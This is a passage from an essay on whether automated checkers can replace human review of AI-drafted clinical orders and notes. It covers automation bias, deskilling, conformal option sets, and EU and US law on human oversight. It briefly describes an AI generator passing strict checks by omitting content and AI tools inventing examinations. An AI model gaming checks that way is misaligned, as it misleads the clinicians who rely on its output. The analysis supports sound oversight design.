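| Allergy mentioned but left out | Needs a recording | Can notice if she remembers | Can notice |
| Old, mistaken penicillin allergy | Can't detect | Needs a test | May doubt it |
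| "Will not have a stroke this year" | Can't confirm | Can't confirm | Can't confirm |
| "Would not want dialysis" | Can't confirm | Can confirm if they discussed it | Can confirm |

For most of these claims, a second reader who never met the patient adds little, so the claims are a weak reason to prefer that kind of human review. They are a much better reason to keep asking the physician who was there. When she confirms that she found no tenderness, she is giving firsthand evidence that no checker can replace.

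Witnesses also forget, so a physician who signs 20 notes at the end of a shift may accept a routine-sounding examination that she never carried out. *One note in three* shows that AI products invent examinations, but it doesn't measure how many of these a clinician would have deleted before signing.

A reviewer who wasn't present can also gather evidence missing from the record by telephoning the patient or examining him again. Software can send the patient a question, but it can't feel his abdomen.

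### Partial remedies and what they cost

Recording a patient's visit gives an automated checker evidence of many events that would otherwise go undocumented. The checker can tell that a telephone call included no physical examination, or that the patient mentioned an allergy. It still can't tell what the physician felt while examining the patient unless she said it aloud. Recording requires consent and secure storage, and some patients may say less if they know about it.

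Transcripts also contain mistakes. When Fox and colleagues first had a model extract facts from real recordings of consultations with actors as patients, it sometimes turned garbled speech into definite facts. After a round of corrections, the lists of facts for 19 of the 57 consultations still had serious problems. The researchers eventually reduced that number to four.

The obvious way to find out about tablets a patient takes at home is to ask the patient. Suppose 2% of patients with potassium orders take unrecorded supplements, and 80% of those say so when asked. Among 10,000 of these patients, asking would identify 160 of the 200 cases, but staff would have to ask all 10,000, including some who are asleep, confused or too ill to answer. Asking is probably worthwhile for potassium, but a patient can't answer 30 questions about every summary.

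Software can also mark the claims it couldn't confirm. The checking instructions in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* tell a model to compare claims with the treating clinician's summary, and not to accept a claim just because it is medically plausible. The model labels a claim with no match "not addressed", as VeriFact does. If the summary raises a diagnosis only as a possibility, a claim that states it as definite counts as contradicted. These labels don't overstate what the software confirmed, but there can be a lot of them. If a tenth of the claims are unconfirmed, a physician who reads 20 summaries a day, each with 30 claims, will see 60 marks and may stop reading them. It would be better to mark only the claims that could change the treatment.

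The most restrictive option is to let the generator write only what a checker can confirm. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines whether language models can back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. In one test, a model has to copy, unchanged, a single guideline passage that supports the whole claim. Software can then easily detect invented support by searching for the exact words. But a real quotation can come from an outdated guideline or one that doesn't apply to the patient.

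*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) applies a similar restriction to notes of doctor-patient conversations. Its checker accepts "tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat) if someone stated a heart rate of 120. It rejects a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, even a likely one. It always accepts "not documented", because that phrase makes no claim about the patient.

That rule is sensible for a single entry, but a note with "not documented" in every field would pass the check despite being useless. A generator can therefore easily satisfy strict rules by writing less. It would then make fewer of the false statements that checkers are good at finding and more of the omissions they usually miss.

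## Can a person make the final decision without searching for errors?

Physicians already base decisions on facts they haven't checked. A physician who reads a potassium level of 3.2 doesn't rerun the blood test. If automated verification handled the search for errors, she wouldn't recalculate the dose either, but she would still decide whether this patient should have the drug now.

### What the physician adds

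Suppose the order is for a woman in the last days of her life. Her potassium is 3.2, the dose of 30 mEq is right, and every check passes. But the tablets are hard to swallow, treatment would require more blood tests, and yesterday she told the physician that she wants no more needles. The physician should refuse the order, and doesn't need to open the lab results to do so.

For another patient, an infusion would work faster than tablets but would need close monitoring. If one nurse is looking after 12 patients that night, tablets may be the safer choice. The physician knows about the staffing because she is on the ward. She also takes responsibility for the choice, so the patient has someone who can explain it.

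None of this requires her to recheck each fact, but she depends on the facts being right. If the 3.2 belongs to another patient and the checker missed the mix-up, she will make a careful decision about the wrong person. Without opening the chart, she may also miss problems she would have noticed by chance. A physician looking up a potassium level might see that the patient's kidneys are getting worse.

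### When the AI does the whole analysis

This division of work suits some AI systems better than others. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, examine it in policing. A narrow tool does one defined task, such as estimating how likely someone is to reoffend, and produces a single score. Its developers can measure its error rate. The officer adds context that the tool lacks, considers its known weaknesses and takes responsibility for the decision, but doesn't have to check how the tool arrived at the score.

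A language model that reads a case file and writes a risk assessment does the officer's analysis for her. She can find a mistake in it only if she already knows the right analysis or works it out herself. Relins and Birks argue that in the first case the AI's contribution is redundant, and in the second she has to repeat the work it was meant to save her. They call this kind of oversight incoherent because it is supposed to provide both the time saved by automation and the safety of human judgment over the same work.

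A hospital would have this problem with an AI that reads a patient's chart, recommends sending him home, and gives a page of reasons. The physician can add that the patient lives alone on the fourth floor. But to find out whether the AI left out a fever from two nights ago or gave it too little weight, she has to read the chart herself.

The argument goes too far in one respect, because checking an answer is often much quicker than producing it. If every claim in the recommendation links to its source, the physician can confirm any one claim in seconds, and an automated checker can confirm most of them for her. Neither can quickly judge whether the AI chose the right facts and weighed them sensibly, and automated checkers are also poor at finding omissions. Delegated search is therefore more promising for specific actions that software can test against a rule than for diagnoses and treatment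 plans, where the physician would still have to form her own view.

Relins and Birks would treat any system that uses a general-purpose model at any step as general-purpose, even if its task looks narrow. They want police forces to pause operational use of such systems until better evaluation methods exist. That seems too strict for a potassium order, which has a correct dose, so a hospital can measure how often a system gets the dose wrong, whichever model it uses.

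They are more convincing about how hard it is to label a use "low-stakes". A police incident summary and a medical visit note can both look like paperwork, but a supervisor may later rely on the summary to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection, and another physician may prescribe from the note.

### What a real decision needs

Even for a simple order, a physician may sign without making a decision. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that an organization can keep human reviewers in name after they have lost the time, evidence or authority to question the AI. Reliance on the AI can grow with each satisfactory use, so a physician who has approved 500 good orders in a row may approve the next one before thinking about the patient.

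She needs alternatives before she can decide. If the screen shows one order and a button marked "sign", the easiest question to answer is whether the order looks acceptable. If it also offers an infusion, a repeat blood test and no treatment, she has to consider which is best.

She also needs to know what the checker couldn't determine. "No discrepancy found" could mean that the order matches a complete list of the patient's home medicines, or that there was no list to compare it with. Unresolved questions that could change the treatment should appear next to the order, where she will see them before signing.

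Then she needs enough time to decide on each order. If she spends one minute on each, 80 orders in a shift take 80 minutes. If the hospital has allowed ten seconds each, or about 13 minutes in total, it can expect her to do little more than sign them.

Finally, she needs the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. If signing takes one click but refusing takes a form and a call to the pharmacy, a tired physician will sign. A manager who asks why she rejects more orders than her colleagues could have the same effect.

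Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people in high-stakes work justify decisions in their own words, and that software make them stop and think before high-impact actions. If the hospital asked for a reason only when she refused, it would encourage her to approve. But if she has to write 80 reasons per shift, she will start pasting the same sentence. It would be better to require reasons only for dangerous drugs and unusual doses.

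They also suggest dividing actions by risk. Software could carry out low-risk actions by itself, a person would confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. No person would review the low-risk actions, but this might give the physician enough time to think about the other orders.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that physicians are approving orders out of habit, because the orders may be good. A simulation would be more informative. The hospital could give physicians orders that pass every check but are wrong for the patient, like the one for the dying woman, and count how many they sign.

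### Choosing from a limited set

An AI can give people a real choice by narrowing the options without picking one. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 people who sorted pictures into 16 everyday categories. On their own, the people were right 76.0% of the time and an image classifier was right 84.8%.

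The software chose the options by a method called conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set how often the right answer should be among them. The classifier gave every category a score between 0 and 1. The researchers then looked at the scores it had given to the right answers for 120 other pictures. The rule for including a category is:

include it if 1 − its score ≤ cutoff

The list will include the right answer about 90% of the time if the cutoff is the 109th smallest of the 120 values of 1 − score for the right answers. A lower cutoff gives shorter lists, which are easier to choose from but omit the right answer more often.

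Some participants had to choose from the list, while others could also select "Other" and name a different category. Those who had to choose from the list were more accurate across the whole range of competitive settings. This is surprising, because they were certain to be wrong whenever the list didn't include the right answer. Being able to select "Other" apparently lost participants more correct answers than it gained them.

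Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, extended the idea to a series of decisions. In their experiment, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a wildfire by choosing which burning square to act on. An AI agent scored each possible action, and the software offered those that scored close enough to the best:

offer an action if its score + a small random boost ≥ best score − width

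The scores run from 0 to 1. At a width of 1, the player can choose any action, and at a width of 0, the player has few options besides the AI's top choice. To find the best width, the researchers developed a method that tries several and then concentrates on the most promising. People using the system scored about 30% higher than people playing alone, and over 2% higher than the AI agent.

Beating the AI is notable because Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Straitouri and colleagues plausibly suggest that doctors could beat the AI too, because they learn things from talking to patients that the software can't easily represent. However, the participants were not professionals. A hospital would also have to find the right width using simulated or past cases, because it could hardly try out bad settings on patients.

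Conformal prediction needs enough past cases. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the method's best-known guarantee holds for any number of cases and may therefore encourage clinicians to use too few. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of past cases a hospital might have drawn, so lists based on the set it has may omit the right answer more often than the guarantee suggests. If the hospital uses only 19 cases and aims to include the right answer 90% of the time, there is about a one in 12 chance that its lists will omit it more than 20% of the time.

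Limits on severe errors are even harder to certify, because severe errors are rare. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method that builds sets of options to limit severe errors in clinical actions. The researchers could certify an overall limit of 5% for two of the three types of medical imaging they tested, and a limit of 1% for none. By a simple calculation at 95% confidence, ruling out an error rate of 5% requires 59 severe cases with no errors, and ruling out 1% requires 299. The researchers tested several claims at once, which requires more cases.

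The best way to decide from such a list is also not fully defined, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. Three treatments on a list may look equally good to a physician even if the AI rates one much higher than the others.

A strict list would also take away the clinician's authority to reject every option. If the right answer were missing from 5% of lists, she would have to choose wrongly in those cases, even when she knew better. A hospital could let her reject the whole list at any time but require a second clinician's agreement before she orders something that isn't on it. That might prevent some careless orders without forcing her to choose from the list, though neither experiment tested it.

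### Blame without control

A physician who signs off without the means to decide can still be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems, and the press coverage of them, and describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over the system. EPIC, a professional community for ethnographers, explains that the name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

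Physicians could be blamed for errors that an automated checker misses. Suppose a hospital tells a physician to leave the search for errors to the checker, the checker passes an order based on another patient's lab result, and investigators find her signature on the order. If she has to answer for that mistake, she will either start searching again, which defeats the purpose of delegating the search, or accept the blame for errors she had no reasonable chance of finding.

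A fairer arrangement would hold the hospital and the software's supplier responsible for what the checker misses, and the physician responsible for whether the treatment suited the patient. The hospital would have to tell everyone in advance, in writing, which errors the checker covers. The physician would still have to act on any error she notices. If she saw a dose of 300 mEq on the screen, she couldn't sign it just because the checker raised no warning. The law may or may not accept this division.

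### Does unaided skill decline?

If software does the searching, doctors will get less practice at it, and they may do it badly when the software fails. Evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

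Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

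This was an observational study, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before to 1,382 after, including those with AI. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which can happen by chance if those earlier rates were unusually high.

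The examinations with AI suggest that something else had changed. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI three months earlier, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. In randomized trials, AI has raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. A less favourable mix of patients would lower the rates both with and without AI, but the second period included more men, who have more adenomas, and the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors in the trials also got worse without AI, which made the AI look better than it was.

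The harm to patients is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. This suggests the growths the doctors missed were mostly smaller or less dangerous, but advanced ones were too rare for the study to rule out a meaningful decline.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

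| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so a decline in finding only those wouldn't show up in their results. Since every doctor went through the phases in the same order, learning during the trial could also have hidden a loss of skill.

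van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, describe what happened there as "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to remove. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the investigators called their own study hypothesis-generating. That seems right, and the hypothesis is plausible enough for hospitals to test their own staff.

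### A better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Skill may decline even if nobody is careless. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Li Gan and Eric Gan model an organization that pays for its staff to practise and bears the full cost of the errors they miss. The organization knows that skill fades without practice and chooses the amount of practice that minimizes its total costs.

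In the model, people and the checker contribute separate evidence about whether an output is wrong, and the contributions add up:

share of errors found = Φ(√(0.25 + skill + checker) − 1.645)

Φ uses the normal distribution to convert a number into a share. The 0.25 represents what people notice without special training, and the 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%. When the checker fails, its contribution drops to zero. In the paper's simulation, the three organizations differ only in how good their checker is.

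| Checker (its contribution) | Skill kept | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (2.25) | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium (6.25) | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong (16) | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strong checker lets its staff lose almost all their skill because practice would improve detection so little. While that checker works, one more unit of skill would raise detection from 99.3% to 99.5%. With the weak checker, the same unit would raise it from about 53% to 64%. A better checker therefore gives an organization less reason to pay for practice, but only while the checker works.

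These figures are illustrative and come from assumed costs and rates of forgetting, not from any real organization. The strong checker is still the better choice on average. Over a long period that includes failures, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. The danger is mainly during failures, when the organization with the strong checker misses 41.3% of errors and the other misses 23.0%.

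If its checker failed, a hospital might not need its physicians to take over the checking. It could stop using the AI and have them write orders themselves, as they do now, but they would need to be good at prescribing, which also takes practice. Or it could keep using the AI and accept more false alarms. In the simulation, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% lets the least skilled staff find 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%.

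Training people after the failure may take too long. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, staff must start with more skill than they need:

starting skill = required skill ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37 × required skill

All of this assumes that someone knows the checker has failed. If a software update makes the checker stop comparing doses with lab results, it may keep reporting no discrepancies. Under delegated search, the physician then has no reason to look for errors, and nobody starts retraining. The hospital therefore has to keep testing the checker on new cases, in addition to testing its staff.

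### Keeping people able to check

Other professions require regular practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Operators also take a yearly test and rehearse specified emergencies, in a simulator if necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

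Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. In one study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. But regulators also have to measure the practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

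A hospital could adopt similar rules, requiring each reviewer to check a minimum number of orders unaided and take a yearly test, with supervised practice for anyone who falls behind. A small group of pharmacists and physicians might be enough to maintain the skill, if the hospital was prepared to delay less urgent orders during a failure. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

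A hospital can measure whether the practice is working by planting errors. It would add known mistakes to orders that it had otherwise verified, switch the checker off, and count both the errors people missed and the correct orders they flagged. This test needs many cases. With 100 wrong orders, a group that really finds 50% of errors could plausibly appear to find between about 40% and 60%. The hospital could pool results from several people or repeated tests, but it can't expect a short yearly quiz to detect a gradual decline.

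People can also practise by judging a case before they see the AI's answer. For a random 2% of orders, the software could hide the draft until the physician had looked up the potassium level and entered her own dose. Out of 10,000 orders, that would be 200, which would take less than seven hours at two minutes each. These would be real cases with natural errors, and any disagreement between her dose and the draft would be worth investigating, whichever was wrong.

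None of this is enough for trainees, who can't maintain a skill they haven't learned. A medical student who starts on a ward where software checks every dose may never have found a wrong dose herself when the software first fails. She would need to check orders by hand for a while before relying on the software, even if an experienced colleague could manage with a few hours of practice a year.

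## What does the law require of people in medical decisions?

A law can require a person to check AI output for errors, to make the decision, or only to be able to intervene. Most rules that apply to medical AI in December 2026 require one of the last two. The clearest exception is Texas, which requires clinicians to review AI-generated records. A duty to check can also come from a product's instructions or from malpractice law, so a physician who signs a potassium order without looking for errors could lose a lawsuit even after complying with every statute.

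### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Most software that recommends diagnoses or treatments needs that assessment, so a system that drafts potassium orders would probably be high-risk, while a program that only transcribes a physician's dictation probably would not be.

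Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. Manufacturers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output

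*Article 14* also calls for a "stop" button or a similar way to halt the system safely.

Monitoring for anomalies comes closest to error detection, but it concerns how the system is working in general. A physician might do it by noticing that the software has started ordering potassium for patients with normal results. Article 14 doesn't tell her to recalculate each dose. Where legislators wanted people to verify individual results, they wrote an explicit requirement. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, but there is no such rule for medicine.

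The article also describes oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists accuracy, robustness and record keeping among these requirements. An automated checker could help a manufacturer meet them, which would leave less risk for the overseer to deal with. It couldn't replace the overseer, because the Act requires overseers to be "natural persons".

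According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, which could matter more in practice. If the instructions require a physician to verify every order against the chart, the hospital has to arrange for that, even though Article 14 doesn't require it. A manufacturer that fears lawsuits has good reason to include such an instruction. But one that can convince its assessor that a checker finds errors reliably could write instructions that leave the search to the checker.

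The AI Act's clause on automation bias offers less protection than it appears to. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts the duty on manufacturers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A manufacturer can warn physicians about automation bias, but the hospital decides how many orders each of them must sign in an hour. Awareness may not help much either, since bad advice still misled the trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

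### What has changed since the AI Act passed

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), a year later than originally planned (Mondaq, *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*). The Act lists a few medical uses separately, including software that triages emergency patients, and the rules for those uses start on 2 December 2027.

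Some systems may escape the rules for much longer. Soares (2026) explains in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the Act is not retroactive, so a system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its maker significantly modifies it. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2030 even if they are not modified. A hospital could therefore buy an order-drafting system in July 2028 and use it for years without appointing an overseer under Article 26. This loophole is probably smaller for generative AI than for older software, because developers often replace the underlying model, and a new model could well count as a significant modification.

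The requirements may change too. Mondaq reports that the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where EU device law already protects patients at least as well as the AI Act, and limit the Act's requirements in those areas. So nobody yet knows exactly what Article 14 will require of a potassium-ordering system in 2028.

The amendments also narrow the term "safety component" to parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and exclude software that only adds convenience or efficiency. Nearly the same checker could therefore be classified differently depending on whether its manufacturer sells it as protection against overdoses or as a way to save time.

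One AI Act duty already applies to hospitals. Providers and users of AI must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The amendments softened this duty, which originally required them to ensure AI literacy.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and is stricter about who decides. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A decision about whether to give a patient a drug would usually be significant enough.

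There are exceptions, but they are narrow when the decision uses health data. The hospital needs suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. If it relies on consent, the patient must be able to give her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. A clinic could use these exceptions for an autonomous eye test, because a patient can agree to it beforehand and ask for a specialist afterwards. They are less useful when an unconscious patient needs potassium, because she cannot consent.

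A signature alone won't satisfy Article 22, although the article doesn't mention searching for errors. European data protection authorities advise that human involvement must be meaningful, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an automated checker does the search for errors, a physician who sees the potassium result, the dose, the checker's findings and the patient is probably still considering all the relevant data, even if she doesn't redo the calculation, but a physician who sees only a green tick probably isn't.

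In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew "strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. A patient's lawyer could apply the same reasoning to medical decisions. If physicians at a hospital sign 9,990 of the 10,000 orders that its software passes, and spend three seconds on each, a court might conclude that the software is making the decisions.

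The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but according to White & Case the EU's legislators were still negotiating those changes after the AI amendments took effect.

### The American exemption for decision support

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 14. The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, and in 2016 Congress exempted certain software that supports clinicians. To qualify, the software must:

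- not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings
- display or analyse medical information
- support a health professional or give her recommendations
- let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on it

The last condition applies to the software and its intended use. It doesn't require the physician to check anything, and she doesn't break federal device law by not checking. A program that recommends 30 mEq could meet the condition by showing the potassium result of 3.2 and the dosing rule, even if hardly anyone read them.

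*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding FDA guidance from January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA generally expects exempt software to offer options. But when only one option is clinically appropriate, it no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that recommends only that option, provided the software meets the other conditions. This change is relevant to the potassium order because a dosing rule with one right answer might qualify.

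Delegated search fits this exemption badly. The exemption assumes that a clinician can examine the reasoning and will not rely mainly on the software, but a checker is useful under delegated search because she relies on it. A checker sold to take over the physician's search for errors would probably be a device and need FDA authorization. The FDA regulates products and mostly leaves the practice of medicine to the states, so it might do little if a hospital bought exempt software and told its physicians to rely on it. But the hospital would then be using the software in a way that its maker had disclaimed, which would look bad in court.

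Roughly, then, Congress accepts independent review in place of FDA review. Once the FDA has authorized a device for use without a clinician, as it did with the retinopathy software, no federal device rule requires anyone to check the result.

Few, if any, generative AI devices have taken that route. An FDA official told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none based on generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts one, an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025, in which a language model talks to the patient and a fixed protocol determines the treatment. The disagreement seems to be about whether a device counts as generative AI if it uses a generative model only for conversation.

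### Hospital orders and standing protocols

Federal payment rules apply more directly to the potassium order. Hospitals that take Medicare patients must give drugs on the orders of a practitioner responsible for the patient's care, and that practitioner must sign the orders. The rules require the practitioner to make a decision but include no instructions for finding errors.

The same rules allow standing orders, which let staff treat a patient before a practitioner signs. The hospital's medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders approve a protocol in advance, and a practitioner signs promptly after each use. Many hospitals treat low potassium this way. A nurse sees a result of 3.2, looks up the dose in the protocol and gives it, and the physician signs later.

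The regulators wrote the rule with nurses and pharmacists in mind, and it is unclear whether they would accept software in that role if nobody at the bedside had any discretion. A hospital could argue that software applying the same protocol does only what the nurse does. This is true of the arithmetic, and software with fixed rules is less likely than a tired nurse to misread a table. But the nurse also sees the patient, and may notice that he is vomiting or has stopped passing urine.

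### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is a discussion paper, not guidance. The agency states that the paper proposes no policy changes, sets no expectations for evidence, and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it.

The paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. The four levels of independence are providing information without directing anyone, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. In the paper's examples, as given by Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low-risk, but advice on adjusting insulin is high-risk, even though both are only information. Software that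 independently prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An instruction still counts as an instruction if it includes "talk to your doctor".

This scale is hard to apply to replacing human review because "supervision" can mean very different things. A physician who recalculates every dose is supervising, but so is one who leaves the calculations to a checker and only decides on treatment. If a physician signs everything without checking doses or deciding on treatment, the system still looks supervised on paper, although in practice it acts alone.

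Two passages concern automated checks. The first is about adjudicators, the experts who grade a device's answers in tests before it goes on sale. The FDA wants them to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the model inside it. Innolitics, which helps companies seek FDA clearance, quotes the paper as adding that this would "still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics reads this as written confirmation that LLM judges are admissible. It has an interest in that reading, given its business and its campaign for such judges since 2024, but the sentence would make little sense if the FDA had ruled them out.

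However, Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies can share many errors, so corporate independence isn't enough. An LLM adjudicator could meet the FDA's condition and still mark the device's wrong dose as correct. To address this, the FDA could also ask how often the adjudicator misses errors that clinicians have confirmed.

The other passage is Question 20, which asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring after a device goes on sale. That monitoring might include repeating the original tests at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for a decline in performance. Such an agent would mostly look for problems across many cases, some time after they occurred. It could detect that wrong potassium orders had doubled since a software update, but it would not stop an individual overdose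 unless someone also set it up to check draft orders before they reached the patient.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is sceptical because the agency has offered a similar trade for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the monitoring might require new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* describes changes to the statute as almost certainly necessary.

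Formal rules may take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. However, Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the director of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal this time is "formal policy guidance".

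### What commenters told the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, broadly supports the two-part risk scale but wants it to be more precise. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place similar products at different levels. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the actual risk. It also prefers testing devices on specific tasks to the FDA's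 idea of assessing their general "competency", which the agency modelled on how medicine examines and licenses doctors.

The Chamber also wants the FDA to consider "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" between the output and the clinical action. A reviewer who stops half the errors halves the risk, so this is reasonable in principle, but presence and qualifications are poor measures of how many errors someone stops. The radiologists who followed wrong mammogram suggestions were well qualified. If the FDA gives companies credit for a human reviewer, it should base the credit on how many of the device's errors such reviewers catch in tests, and give the same credit for an automated checker that catches as many.

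Clinicians and patient groups have asked for closer monitoring and broader oversight. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because current standards are looser than they should be. In her experience, vendors don't always make sure their products keep working well. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, also wants more oversight of general chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health.

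### State laws

American states license clinicians, so they have more say over who may make a medical decision. California, Texas and Illinois have passed laws on AI, each requiring something different of the human.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has applied since January 2025 to health insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may do that, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law is mainly about who decides, but it also requires the reviewer to look at the case, so an insurer can't have them sign refusals based only on the software's output. The reviewer doesn't have to audit the software's analysis. The ban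 doesn't cover approvals, which suggests that legislators were more worried about patients losing treatment than about insurers paying for too much of it.

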